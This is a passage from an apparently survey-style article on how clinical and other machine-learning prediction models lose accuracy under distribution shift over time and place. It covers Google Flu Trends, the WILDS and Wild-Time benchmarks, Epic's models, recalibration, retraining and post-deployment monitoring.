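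The share of patients with kidney injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting the old average would overestimate the risk by about a quarter for this reason alone. Guan and colleagues note in their review that the relation between the inputs and the injury also changed. Sharon Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, found the same pattern for deaths within 30 days of admission. Calibration worsened less for random forests and neural networks than for regressions.

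A model's ability to rank patients by risk can also decline gradually. Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, used records of 227,087 heart operations at 42 UK hospitals. They trained five models on operations from 2012–2016, then tested them and EuroSCORE II, the successor to EuroSCORE, on operations from January 2017 to March 2019. The AUROC of all six declined.

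| Model | AUROC at the start of 2017 (trend line) | Fall over 27 months |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.839 | 0.010 |
| EuroSCORE II | 0.766 | 0.016 |
| XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 0.843 | 0.018 |
| Logistic regression | 0.831 | 0.025 |
| Neural network | 0.831 | 0.038 |

The falls in the table are the published monthly trend multiplied by 27. The sixth model, a support vector machine, fell by 0.024. These losses are small, and the average gap between predicted and observed risks hardly changed for the four best models. The paper's very strong statistical evidence for a decline may be overstated, because at least some of its margins of error were calculated as if 1,000 random resamples of the same patients were separate measurements.

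### The pandemic and models that held up

COVID-19 changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, cite a hospital that switched off a sepsis model after its alerts more than doubled during the pandemic. A rise in alerts does not prove that the model got worse at ranking patients by risk, since more patients may have been seriously ill, but staff still have to answer every alert.

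Their own models held up well in the same period. The researchers trained separate models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at a community hospital and a specialist centre for heart disease and diabetes, both in Germany. The training data ended in 2017 at one and 2018 at the other, and the researchers tested the models on each later year up to 2021. They found no significant difference in AUROC between any two years and no surge in alerts during the pandemic. For example, the AUROC for kidney injury at the community hospital was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021.

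Calibration did shift for sepsis and delirium. To find out whether this would have led to worse decisions, the researchers calculated the net benefit, which gives credit for true alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alerts, N is the number of patients and t is the risk at which staff would act. At a threshold of 10%, nine false alerts cancel out the benefit of one true alert. Net benefit did not change significantly at the thresholds that mattered to doctors, so the calibration shift was probably too small to affect many decisions.

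The test had limited power to detect a fall for the rarer conditions because only 1.5% to 2.1% of patients had sepsis and 1.2% to 2.2% had delirium. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus, the company that developed the models. In their earlier work, however, the average AUROC of the same kind of models fell only from 0.948 on stored records to 0.942 in live use.

Other models' performance has also changed slowly. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million Maryland hospital discharges in which models that predicted, at emergency admission, whether patients would die stayed effective for more than a year and then declined gradually. Zhou and colleagues found that AUROCs stayed roughly stable for predicting death among patients waiting for a liver transplant between 2005 and 2017, and for identifying findings on Boston chest X-rays between 2010 and 2018. The Boston data grouped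 dates into three-year ranges, which may have hidden short-term falls. Sepsis Watch still had a high AUROC in Ohio about five years after its training data were collected.

### When a model's alerts change the outcomes

A model that helps doctors prevent complications can appear to have failed. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and without treatment 40 of those 100 would develop a complication, as would 45 of the other 900. If doctors ignore the alerts, the model has a PPV of 40% and a sensitivity of 40/85, or 47%. If they treat the flagged patients and prevent half of the 40 complications, the PPV falls to 20% and the sensitivity to 20/65, or 31%, although the model and the patients are the same.

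Retraining on these records can do harm. The new model would learn that such patients have a 20% risk, but their risk is that low only because an alert led to treatment. If the hospital's alert threshold were 30%, the new model would not flag them, doctors might stop treating them early, and their risk would go back up to 40%.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is, as when a sepsis alert prompts the orders that count as evidence of sepsis. This effect was probably small in the comparison of Epic's two models. Its size elsewhere is uncertain because ordinary records do not show what would have happened without the alert. A hospital can measure the effect by withholding alerts for a random group of patients, as the MetroHealth trial did, but this is hard to justify once staff believe the alerts save lives.

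### What recalibration and retraining recover

Recalibration corrects the predicted risks and leaves the rest of the model alone. A common method fits two numbers, a and b, to recent patients:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

Changing a moves all the predicted risks up or down, and changing b spreads them out or draws them together. By 2011, the original EuroSCORE predicted an average mortality of 7.6%, but actual mortality was 2.8%. Setting a to about −1.05 and keeping b at 1 would roughly correct the average. This multiplies every patient's predicted odds of dying by 0.35, so a predicted risk of 20% becomes 8%.

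Recalibration needs few recent patients because it estimates only one or two numbers. It leaves the AUROC unchanged, as with the children's X-ray model. It therefore suits models like those of Davis and colleagues, which still ranked patients well but overestimated their risks. It could not have fixed the recurrent network in Boston, which had an AUROC of 0.525 and so ranked patients barely better than chance.

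Retraining can improve the ranking, but the gain may be modest if the inputs stay the same. Dong and colleagues fitted a new logistic regression on UK patients from 2012–2016, using the EuroSCORE II inputs. Its AUROC on later patients was 0.819, compared with 0.800 for EuroSCORE II. Random forests and XGBoost reached about 0.835 with the same inputs, so switching to a more flexible model added almost as much as the newer data.

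The paper also reports that the average calibration error fell from 36 percentage points to less than one. The 36-point figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own patient data, in which EuroSCORE II predicted an average risk of about 3% and 2.8% of patients died. Predictions that low could not have an average error anywhere near 36 points, so the researchers may have rescaled the scores before measuring the error.

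Developers who retrain a model must also decide how much old data to keep. Zhou and colleagues compared models trained on all earlier data with models trained on only the last four periods (years for most datasets, months for COVID-19). For intensive care, liver transplants and chest X-rays, models trained on the full history did better once they were at least a year old. The larger sample seems to explain this, because the advantage disappeared when the researchers cut the full history down to the size of the recent data.

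Models trained on recent data did better in a national collection of 941,140 patients hospitalized with COVID-19, where the disease and its treatment changed quickly and a few months of records provided plenty of examples. Complex models also lost their advantage over time. Neural networks were at first slightly better than logistic regression at predicting survival from lung and colon cancer, but were worse after four or five years.

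Training a network on one period after another can work less well than training it on all periods at once. In Wild-Time's mortality task, a network trained on each period in turn had an AUROC of 0.634 on later patients, compared with 0.729 for one trained on all the earlier periods together. Guan and colleagues warn that updating a network may make it lose what it learned earlier, including about rare diseases that will appear again.

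### Monitoring a model in use

Hospitals can update a model on a fixed schedule or when its performance falls. Davis and colleagues recommend updating once or twice a year and also responding to periods of rapid change. Responding to rapid change requires monitoring, but *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

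The simplest rule compares a model's recent performance, M₁, with its performance before release, M₀, and raises an alarm if

M₀ − M₁ > τ

where τ is the largest fall the hospital will accept. Dolin and colleagues propose a formal statistical test, so that the hospital knows how often chance alone would cause an alarm. The difficulty is that M₁ depends on knowing the true outcomes, which may arrive late, cost a lot to collect or never become available. Hospitals can monitor the inputs and scores in the meantime, but the tissue-slide results showed that a large change in inputs need not harm a model.

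Even with complete outcomes, one hospital may have too few cases to show whether a model has declined. The UK heart-surgery data average about 750 operations and 21 deaths per hospital per year. With so few deaths, the margin of error for an AUROC near 0.83 is about ±0.11, by a standard formula. A hospital could not detect any of the declines in the UK study from a year of its own data, and would have to pool data with other hospitals.

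Large calibration errors are much easier to notice than small ones. At the 2011 rates for the original EuroSCORE, the same hospital would expect 57 deaths in a year and record 21. With a 25% overestimate, like the one that the falling rate of kidney injury would cause, it would expect about 26 deaths and record 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Singh and colleagues designed a method to catch losses that an average would hide. It tests whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a set limit for any sufficiently large group of patients, then looks for the inputs that could explain the loss. Developers can correct the model for that group without changing its predictions for everyone else. But small groups have even fewer outcomes than a whole hospital, so monitoring them takes more data or more time.

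### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known public example of a model that got worse over time. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate the level of flu in the United States from people's Google searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, but its figures arrived one to two weeks late, while Google could count searches within a day.

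Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues at Google and the CDC described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They took 50 million common searches and measured how closely the weekly frequency of each one followed the CDC's past figures. They then added together the 45 searches that gave the best fit and used their combined share of all searches, Q, to estimate the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, I:

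logit(I) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q)

The model had only two weights, but choosing 45 searches from 50 million left a lot of room for chance matches. It did well at first. On held-out data from 2007 and 2008, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures across nine regions.

In spring 2009 a new strain of flu, H1N1, began to spread outside the usual winter season, and Flu Trends greatly underestimated the first wave. Google revised the model that autumn to use a different set of searches. But in the 2012–13 season, according to Yao and colleagues, the model's estimate was about double the true level.

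David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy, Gary King and Alessandro Vespignani found in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, so the 2012–13 season was the worst part of a long run of errors. They blamed the failure in 2009, when H1N1 arrived in spring, on how Google chose searches. Flu usually comes in winter, and so do many unrelated things, such as high-school basketball. Google's team had removed some obviously irrelevant searches by hand, but the model still partly detected winter instead of flu.

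One proposed explanation for the later overestimates is that Google changed its own search engine. It had begun to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could increase searches about flu without any more people having it. This would be concept shift, because the same number of searches would now correspond to fewer people with flu.

Google could have corrected much of the error in Flu Trends, because the CDC kept publishing new figures and the errors were similar from one week to the next. Lazer and colleagues found that a simple projection from CDC figures a few weeks old was more accurate than Flu Trends. Combining the two was more accurate than using either alone, so the searches still contained useful information.

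In 2015 Shihao Yang, Mauricio Santillana and Samuel Kou extended this approach in a model called ARGO. It combines search data with recent CDC figures and recalculates all its weights every week from the previous two years of data, so a search term whose volume stops tracking flu soon loses its influence. ARGO was considerably more accurate than Flu Trends, including in the seasons when Flu Trends had failed. Google stopped publishing its own estimates, also in 2015.

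## Satellite, wildlife and other benchmarks across regions and years

Outside medicine, researchers study distribution shift largely through benchmarks, which are collections of datasets for comparing models. WILDS mainly covers changes of place, equipment or user, and Wild-Time covers changes over time. Both include only datasets on which models had large losses, so their results do not show how often such losses occur.

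### How researchers built the two benchmarks

Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field to choose the ten WILDS datasets, which include satellite images, photographs of animals, product reviews and computer code. They divided each dataset into domains, such as countries, cameras or reviewers. Some tasks test a model on domains absent from its training data, while others test it on domains that were in the training data and judge it by the one where it does worst. The two satellite tasks combine these tests.

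Each dataset had to reflect a real use, have training data varied enough for a better method to learn from, and cause a standard model to lose a lot of performance. For the satellite tasks, Koh and colleagues measured this loss by comparing the standard model with one trained partly on data from the new years or countries, testing both on the same images.

Yao and colleagues built Wild-Time from five dated datasets with six tasks, two of which use the Boston hospital records. They required a large loss that developed gradually. To separate training from testing, they tried dates that put between 40% and 80% of the data in the training period, and kept the date with the largest gap between earlier and later scores.

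### Averages and worst groups in WILDS

The main WILDS scores give extra weight to the groups on which models do badly. Average scores on the same tasks fell much less.

| WILDS task | Main score | Change | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use from satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% to 32.3% | Accuracy on all images | 57.4% to 53.0% |
| Village wealth from satellite images | Correlation, lower of urban and rural | 0.60 to 0.45 | Correlation, all villages | 0.83 to 0.78 |
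| Animals in camera-trap photographs | Macro F1 | 47.0 to 31.0 | Accuracy | 75.7% to 71.6% |

In the land-use task, a network sorts images into 62 types of building or land. Koh and colleagues trained it on 76,863 images from before 2013 and tested it on images of other locations from 2016 onwards. Accuracy fell most in Africa, from 69.1% on images from before 2013, one of the network's two best regional results, to 32.3% on the later images. In the other four regions, accuracy on the later images was between 55% and 59%.

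The raw fall in Africa was 36.8 points. The model trained on a mixture of old and new images was at least 48.6% accurate in every region, so at least 16.3 points of the fall are due to shift. The rest may be due to harder images, or to too few recent African images in the mixture.

A shortage of training images cannot be the only cause of the lower accuracy in Africa, because Oceania also had few and had the highest accuracy on the later images. Africa had a different mix of buildings, with fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes. Koh and colleagues suggest that it also changed more over the period. Accuracy declined gradually, with no sharp drop when a new satellite sensor came into use in 2014. Testing the model in every region but only on old images would not have revealed the problem.

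The poverty task covers 19,669 villages in 23 African countries. A network estimates an index of household assets from daytime satellite images and night-time brightness. Koh and colleagues test it in countries it did not train on. A correlation of 0.60 means the estimates account for about 36% of the variation in wealth (0.60²), and a correlation of 0.45 means they account for about 20%.

The overall correlation stayed high because towns are richer than the countryside, so a model can do well just by telling them apart. Within rural areas, the signs of wealth may differ between countries. A metal roof indicates a richer household in Kenya and Uganda but might indicate a poorer one elsewhere. The size of the loss is a little uncertain because the comparison model had trained on villages from the test countries. Neighbouring villages tend to be similarly wealthy, so that model may have learned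 about some neighbourhoods directly.

Camera traps are fixed cameras that take a picture when something moves. The WILDS collection has 203,029 photographs from 323 of them, with 182 labels that include "empty". Macro F1 calculates a score for each of the K labels and then averages the scores:

macro F1 = (1/K) × Σₖ 2 × PPVₖ × sensitivityₖ / (PPVₖ + sensitivityₖ)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Suppose 95 of 100 photographs show deer and five show ocelots, and a model labels every animal a deer. Its accuracy is 95%, but its F1 is 0.97 for deer and 0 for ocelots, which gives a macro F1 of 0.49 (49 on the scale used in WILDS). Koh and colleagues chose this measure because endangered species are rare and often the most important to monitor.

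At new cameras, macro F1 fell by 16 points and accuracy by about four. The network had probably learned to associate certain animals with certain backgrounds. The result also depends on which cameras are in the test. At the 32 cameras used to choose between models, accuracy was 62.7% and macro F1 was 37.4. At the 48 test cameras, accuracy was higher (71.6%) but macro F1 was lower (31.0). The two sets had different species and different shares of empty photographs.

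A worst-group score can exaggerate the effect of shift, as it does in another WILDS task, predicting star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews. Average accuracy for new reviewers was 71.9%, while accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 53.8%. Koh and colleagues report this 18-point difference as the gap. But each reviewer had only 75 test reviews, so even if the model were equally accurate for everyone, chance would put the 10th percentile at 65.4%. Chance therefore accounts for more than a third of the gap. Average accuracy was only 2.8 points lower for new reviewers than for familiar ones.

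Average scores can also fall substantially. On the same photographs of wheat heads, a model trained without images from the test countries averaged 49.6% accuracy, while one trained on a mixture that included those countries averaged 63.3%. The average drop was even larger on the tumour-detection task.

### Photographs, headlines and paper titles over time

The table shows the four Wild-Time tasks that do not use hospital records. The last column gives a model's accuracy on the later data when it is trained on data from all periods.

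| Wild-Time task | Earlier period | Later period | Later period, trained on all periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of students in yearbook photographs | 98.0% | 79.5% | 94.6% |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 57.8% |
| Topic of news headlines | 79.4% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Field of research papers, from their titles | 53.8% | 45.9% | 52.1% |

The yearbook task has the largest loss. Yao and colleagues trained a small network to label American high-school students as male or female from portraits taken between 1930 and 1970, then tested it on portraits from 1971 to 2013. Hairstyles, glasses and the habit of smiling for the camera changed over those decades. Accuracy fell to 63% in the worst year, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, but it was higher in the early 1990s than in the early 1980s. Fashions can become more like those in the training data again, so a model's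 age is only a rough guide to its accuracy.

The headlines come from HuffPost and the paper titles from the preprint server arXiv. New events and research topics change which words go with each category. "Neural network attack", for example, was at first a computer security phrase but became more common in machine learning. This is another case of concept shift, and a model that learned the old association would assign later papers to the wrong field.

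The satellite task uses the same training images as the WILDS version. Models lost 4.0 points on it over time, close to the 4.4-point loss in average accuracy that Koh and colleagues found, but only about a quarter of the 16.3-point loss in the worst region. The smaller loss might be acceptable for mapping land use across the world, but the average is not a reliable guide for planning aid in Africa.

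Models trained on all periods did nearly as well on the later data as the original models did on the earlier data, so the later examples do not seem to be much harder. But the published description does not make clear whether these models were trained on some of the test examples, which would inflate their scores. One hospital task, predicting readmission within 15 days, is also an exception. The original models' accuracy fell from 73.0% on earlier patients to 61.3% on later ones, but models trained on all periods reached only 57.2% on the later patients, so the fall is not clear evidence of harm from shift.

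Yao and colleagues give the average fall across Wild-Time as 20%. The scores in their own main comparison imply less.

| Task | Fall in points | Fall relative to the earlier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yearbook photographs | 18.5 | 19% |
| Satellite images | 4.0 | 7% |
| Hospital readmission | 11.7 | 16% |
| Death in hospital (AUROC × 100) | 18.0 | 20% |
| News headlines | 9.0 | 11% |
| Paper titles | 7.8 | 15% |
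| Average | 11.5 | 15% |

Using each task's worst later period instead of its average would give a fall of about 18 points, or 22%. The published figure is closer to these worst-case results than to the averages. Even the 11.5-point fall is probably larger than an ordinary choice of dates would give, because the researchers picked the split with the largest gap.

### Real shifts that caused little loss

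Both teams also describe datasets that they left out. In several of these, a real change of place, time or user made little difference.

| Shift | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Driving photographs, from New York to California | −1.0 point |
| Driving photographs, from all hours to outside daytime only | +2.6 points |
| Amazon reviews, from 2000–2013 to 2014–2018 | −1.1 points in the worst year |
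| Yelp reviews, from 2006–2013 to 2014–2019 | About −3 points in the worst year |
| Yelp reviews, from familiar to new reviewers | +0.6 points |
| Rain and snow forecasts, from October–April to May–August | −1.5 points |

The figures for the forecasts and for the two changes of year in reviews come from comparisons with models trained on data from the later period. The other figures compare a model's scores on familiar and new data, so differences in difficulty between the two could affect them.

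The driving result depends on the task, which was only to detect whether each of nine kinds of object, such as a bus or a pedestrian, appeared anywhere in the picture. Koh and colleagues cite other work in which models did worse at night when they had to mark where objects were. A car's tail lights may reveal that it is there without showing enough of it to draw an accurate box around it.

On Amazon reviews, the loss from switching to a new type of product varied by product. A model trained on reviews of books, films, household goods and electronics scored 75.2% on clothing reviews, compared with 83.0% for a model trained on clothing reviews. The gap was two points for pet supplies and small or absent for most other products. Training on four product types instead of books alone, with the same number of reviews, gave slightly better results on most new types.

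Police stops in New York show that a large gap between groups need not come from distribution shift. Koh and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. At a threshold that caught 60% of the weapons, 36% of the white pedestrians it flagged had a weapon, compared with 13.5% of the Black pedestrians. A model trained only on stops of Black pedestrians did no better for them, at 13.1%. Black and Hispanic people made up more than 90% of the stops, so the model had plenty of training data on them. The researchers, who oppose the stop-and-frisk policy and any AI version of it, suggest that biased policing had made the records for some groups less informative.

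Benchmark creators also rejected datasets for reasons other than a small loss. Yao and colleagues rejected one on how strongly drugs bind to their targets because its loss was too sudden. The correlation between predicted and measured binding was 0.36 for later years, compared with 0.72 when the model had trained on all years. Koh and colleagues rejected a genetics dataset partly because training was unstable and results varied widely between cell types.

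These examples show that the selection rule removed mild cases, but they do not show how often models fail, because neither team drew its candidates at random from the uses of AI. The choice of score also makes the datasets that the teams kept look more different from those they left out. In average accuracy, models lost about three to four points on the land use, camera trap and Amazon reviewer datasets, not much more than in the worst year of Yelp reviews.

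### Methods designed for robustness

Ordinary training minimises a model's average error on the training examples. Koh and colleagues compared it with three methods that also use the domain labels. Group DRO concentrates on the group with the highest error. If E_g[ℓ] is the average loss in group g, the method looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of max over g of E_g[ℓ(θ)]

CORAL penalises a network if the features it computes differ between domains in their averages or correlations. IRM penalises features for which the best final classifier would differ between domains. Both are meant to discourage a network from using cues that work in only some places.

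| Score after the shift | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use, worst region | 32.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| Village wealth, lower correlation | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Camera traps, macro F1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Amazon reviews, 10th percentile | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |

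The methods clearly helped on only one of the ten datasets, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments. The group with the worst results there was a minority already in the training data, so giving it more weight helped. Koh and colleagues attribute even the gains from CORAL and IRM on this dataset to extra sampling of the minority. For land use and village wealth, the CORAL and IRM penalties that worked best were the weakest the researchers tried, and so the closest to ordinary training.

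Group DRO has a more basic problem with land use. It concentrates on the group with the worst results in the training data, but African images were among the easiest in the training years, so nothing in that data would lead it to concentrate on Africa.

Yao and colleagues compared ordinary training with 12 alternatives on data from later years, and none of the alternatives was consistently better. Training on each year's data in order raised accuracy on later paper titles from 45.9% to 50.3%, recovering more than half of the loss, probably because the model was trained on the most recent examples last. The same method lowered accuracy on later satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%. Averaging a network's weights from several points in training gave the best result on yearbook photographs (84.3%, compared with 79.5% for ordinary training), but results from ordinary training varied by about six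 points between runs, so the gain may be partly due to chance.

New data helped more reliably than new training methods. Replacing half of the old satellite images with recent ones raised accuracy in the worst region by 16.3 points without enlarging the training set. Sampling villages from all 23 countries instead of 13 or 14 raised the correlation in rural areas from 0.46 to 0.60. Methods made for a particular task can also improve accuracy, such as combining the predictions from a burst of camera-trap pictures.

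### Whether large pretrained models narrow the gaps

Koh and colleagues used image networks that are small by current standards. Later models such as OpenAI's CLIP were trained on far more varied pictures. Like PathGen-CLIP, the model for tissue slides, CLIP can classify images from written descriptions of the categories without further training. In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested two sizes of CLIP on ImageNet and on four variants of it, which include sketches and artistic renderings.

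| Accuracy | ImageNet | Average of four variants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller CLIP, no fine-tuning | 68.3% | 59.5% | 8.8 points |
| Smaller CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 22.2 points |
| Smaller CLIP, StarFT | 82.9% | 64.4% | 18.5 points |
| Larger CLIP, no fine-tuning | 75.6% | 72.0% | 3.6 points |
| Larger CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 84.7% | 65.2% | 19.5 points |
| Larger CLIP, StarFT | 86.4% | 76.1% | 10.3 points |

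Without fine-tuning, the larger model was almost as accurate on the variants as on ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning made it better on ImageNet but seven points worse on the variants. Kim and colleagues' method, StarFT, adds irrelevant phrases such as "on the beach" to the written descriptions and penalises the model if fine-tuning changes how it responds to them, to keep it from depending on backgrounds. StarFT improved both scores, though a gap remained.

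Developers could avoid the damage by not fine-tuning at all, but CLIP is too weak for that on the WILDS tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that its scores on land use and camera traps were consistently low without fine-tuning and much higher with it. One popular remedy averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models:

final weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights

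The best mixtures stayed close to the fine-tuned model, with α at 0.9 for land use and 0.8 for camera traps. They did well on familiar data but improved less on new data. The paper's own method had the best macro F1 at new cameras and tied with a simpler penalty for the best worst-region accuracy on land use. The paper compares average accuracy on familiar images with worst-region accuracy on new ones, so the difference would overstate the effect of shift.

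Results for wildlife are similar. *WildIng* (2026) tests image-and-text models on Terra Incognita, a collection of camera-trap photographs, after training on other collections such as one from the Serengeti. Models with adapters (small trainable parts added to a pretrained network) did worse in the new region than the same kinds of model without them. The paper's own model, designed to transfer between regions, was right on 50% of the photographs in one Terra Incognita test set and 40% in the other.

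Robustness methods still add little in some recent tests. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) introduces a method that combines several classifiers and adjusts the weight of each. On WILDS land use, it beat earlier methods, including IRM. But a version with equal weights scored about as well, so most of the gain came from the set of classifiers and the fixed image features they shared.

Large-scale pretraining can therefore make a model much less sensitive to changes in image style. The evidence is weaker for changes of region or year, where models need fine-tuning to be useful and fine-tuning can bring the sensitivity back.

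### Predictions from tables across US states

Banks, employers and public agencies often make predictions from tables of facts about people, such as age, education and occupation. TableShift, a benchmark Gardner, Popović and Schmidt introduced in 2023, has 15 such prediction tasks with yes-or-no answers, from areas such as finance, education, health and public policy. Some test a model on people from a part of the United States missing from its training data.

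Models that were more accurate on familiar data were generally also more accurate after the shift. Robustness methods could narrow the gap between the two scores, but they lowered accuracy on familiar data. A smaller gap is little use to an agency if it comes from that drop. The gaps tended to be larger where the frequency of the outcome had changed more, which suggests that this change, known as label shift, is a cause.

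Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong reached a different conclusion in the same year with WhyShift, a set of tests built from five tabular datasets. They separated the loss due to a different mix of people from the loss due to concept shift, and found that concept shift was the more common cause. One test applies a California model of personal income to Puerto Rico, where people with the same education and occupation may earn much less.

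The two findings are compatible, because the overall frequency of an outcome depends on both the mix of people and the relation between inputs and outcome:

P(Y) = Σₓ P(Y|X = x) × P(X = x)

If people with the same qualifications earn less in Puerto Rico than in California, fewer of them will have high incomes, and the change will look like label shift to anyone who checks only the totals. If only the mix of people differs, developers can give more weight to Californians who resemble Puerto Ricans. Reweighting cannot correct the model if the same qualifications lead to different pay, so developers would then need either incomes from Puerto Rico or an additional input that explains the difference.

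## How large the fall usually is

Researchers often write up a failure because it surprised them, so well-known cases are a poor guide to the usual loss. Systematic reviews, in which researchers gather every published test they can find, are a better guide, though they have their own biases.

### Epic's other prediction tools

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of the models that Epic supplies with its record software. The studies covered more than 2.3 million patients. Besides sepsis, the models predict deterioration on the ward, readmission within 30 days of discharge, missed appointments and whether a patient is near the end of life.

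| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside studies | Range across outside results | Share of the distance above 0.5 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 | 3% |
| Readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 | 13% |
| End of life | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 | 33% |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 | 56% |
| Sepsis, mostly version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 | 42% to 55% |

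Epic's model for predicting deaths in intensive care scored 0.89 in the only outside study that tested it, compared with the 0.90 Epic reported. Across Epic's models, the loss in ability to rank patients ranged from almost nothing to more than half.

Some of the larger gaps come from the choice of patients. Of the 217,885 patients in the end-of-life studies, 215,731 were in one study of people aged 65 or over, which found an AUROC of 0.82. The other two studies covered only people with cancer, whose risks are closer together and so harder to rank, and found 0.73 and 0.71. Patel and colleagues averaged the results with a random-effects model, which assumes that the true AUROC differs between settings. When results vary this much, the model gives small studies nearly as much weight as large ones, so about 2,000 cancer patients pulled the average down to 0.76. In the study of older people, the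 AUROC was 0.07 below Epic's figure, about half the 0.13 gap in the table.

The lowest readmission score, 0.51, also came from 467 patients who were receiving antibiotics by drip outside hospital. At Duke Raleigh Hospital the same model scored 0.76, better than Epic had reported. The sepsis average depends on method as well as patients. It includes the 0.62 that Kamran and colleagues found using only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but not the 0.87 they found using predictions from the whole stay.

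Patel and colleagues measured the disagreement between results with a statistic called I²:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Here k is the number of results and Q measures how widely they spread compared with their margins of error. If chance were the only cause of the spread, Q would be about k − 1 and I² about zero. I² was at least 93% for all five models. Very large studies push I² up because their margins of error are tiny, but the differences were also large in practice. The deterioration model's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven network alone. Its pooled AUROC has a narrow margin of error (0.77 to 0.80), but that margin applies to the average over many sites and is little help in predicting the score at the next one.

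### Radiology and heart disease

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 image-reading algorithms that had been tested on outside data. It compared each algorithm's score on internal data with its score on outside data, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change on outside data | Algorithms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | 16 | 19% |
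| Loss of less than 0.05 | 28 | 33% |
| Loss of 0.05 to just under 0.10 | 21 | 24% |
| Loss of 0.10 or more | 21 | 24% |

The typical loss was just under 0.05, and about one algorithm in four lost at least twice that. No characteristic of the studies predicted how much an algorithm would lose. The outside datasets were usually smaller than the original ones, so chance probably accounts for some of the largest losses and some of the gains. The scores also come from different measures of performance, so Yu and colleagues did not calculate a pooled average.

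Heart disease models have the longest record of outside testing. In *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021) searched for outside tests of 1,382 models and found 2,030 tests. Most of the models were simple regressions. The median AUROC was 0.77 in the original data and 0.73 in the outside tests.

The median change in AUROC, as a share of its original distance above 0.5, was −11%, equivalent to a fall from 0.77 to 0.74. In a quarter of the tests, the model lost about a third or more of its ability to rank patients, and in another quarter it improved by at least 3%. AUROC was lower than the original in about four in five tests, about the same proportion as in radiology.

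Clinicians on the team also judged how closely the new patients resembled the original ones, considering recruitment setting, eligibility criteria, treatments, time period and length of follow-up.

| Similarity to the original patients | Tests | Median AUROC | Median change | Equivalent loss for a model that starts at 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 123 | 0.78 | −3.7% | 0.01 |
| Moderate | 862 | 0.75 | −9.0% | 0.02 |
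| Distant | 717 | 0.70 | −17.2% | 0.05 |

A hospital whose patients resemble the developer's can therefore expect a smaller loss, but individual results can still be far from the average. Researchers tested one version of EuroSCORE 94 times, and its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.90.

Reviews contain much less information about calibration. Only about half of the cardiovascular tests reported any measure of it, and 86% of the models had no outside information on it. Gulati and colleagues measured calibration themselves by running heart-disease models on data from clinical trials. The typical model's average error was about half the average risk, so if 10% of patients had the outcome, predictions were off by about five percentage points on average.

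Errors of that size can make a model worse than having none. Gulati and colleagues compared the net benefit of using each model with that of treating everyone or no one, at every threshold from half to twice the average risk. In 91% of the 132 tests, the model did worse than one of those policies at some threshold. At a threshold equal to the average risk, though, only 8% of the models did worse. Predictions are most useful there, because a modest difference between patients is enough to change the decision.

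Correcting the average predicted risk cut the share of tests with possible harm from 91% to 73%, and correcting the spread of the predictions as well cut it to 53%. Re-estimating every weight from the new patients cut it only slightly more, to 48%. Most of the avoidable harm therefore came from poor calibration.

### Kidney-injury models followed to new hospitals

The cleanest estimates of loss compare the same model's score on its original data with its score elsewhere. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) lists seven studies that allow this comparison for models predicting kidney injury one or two days ahead.

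| Patients and source of the data | AUROC, original data | AUROC, outside or later data |
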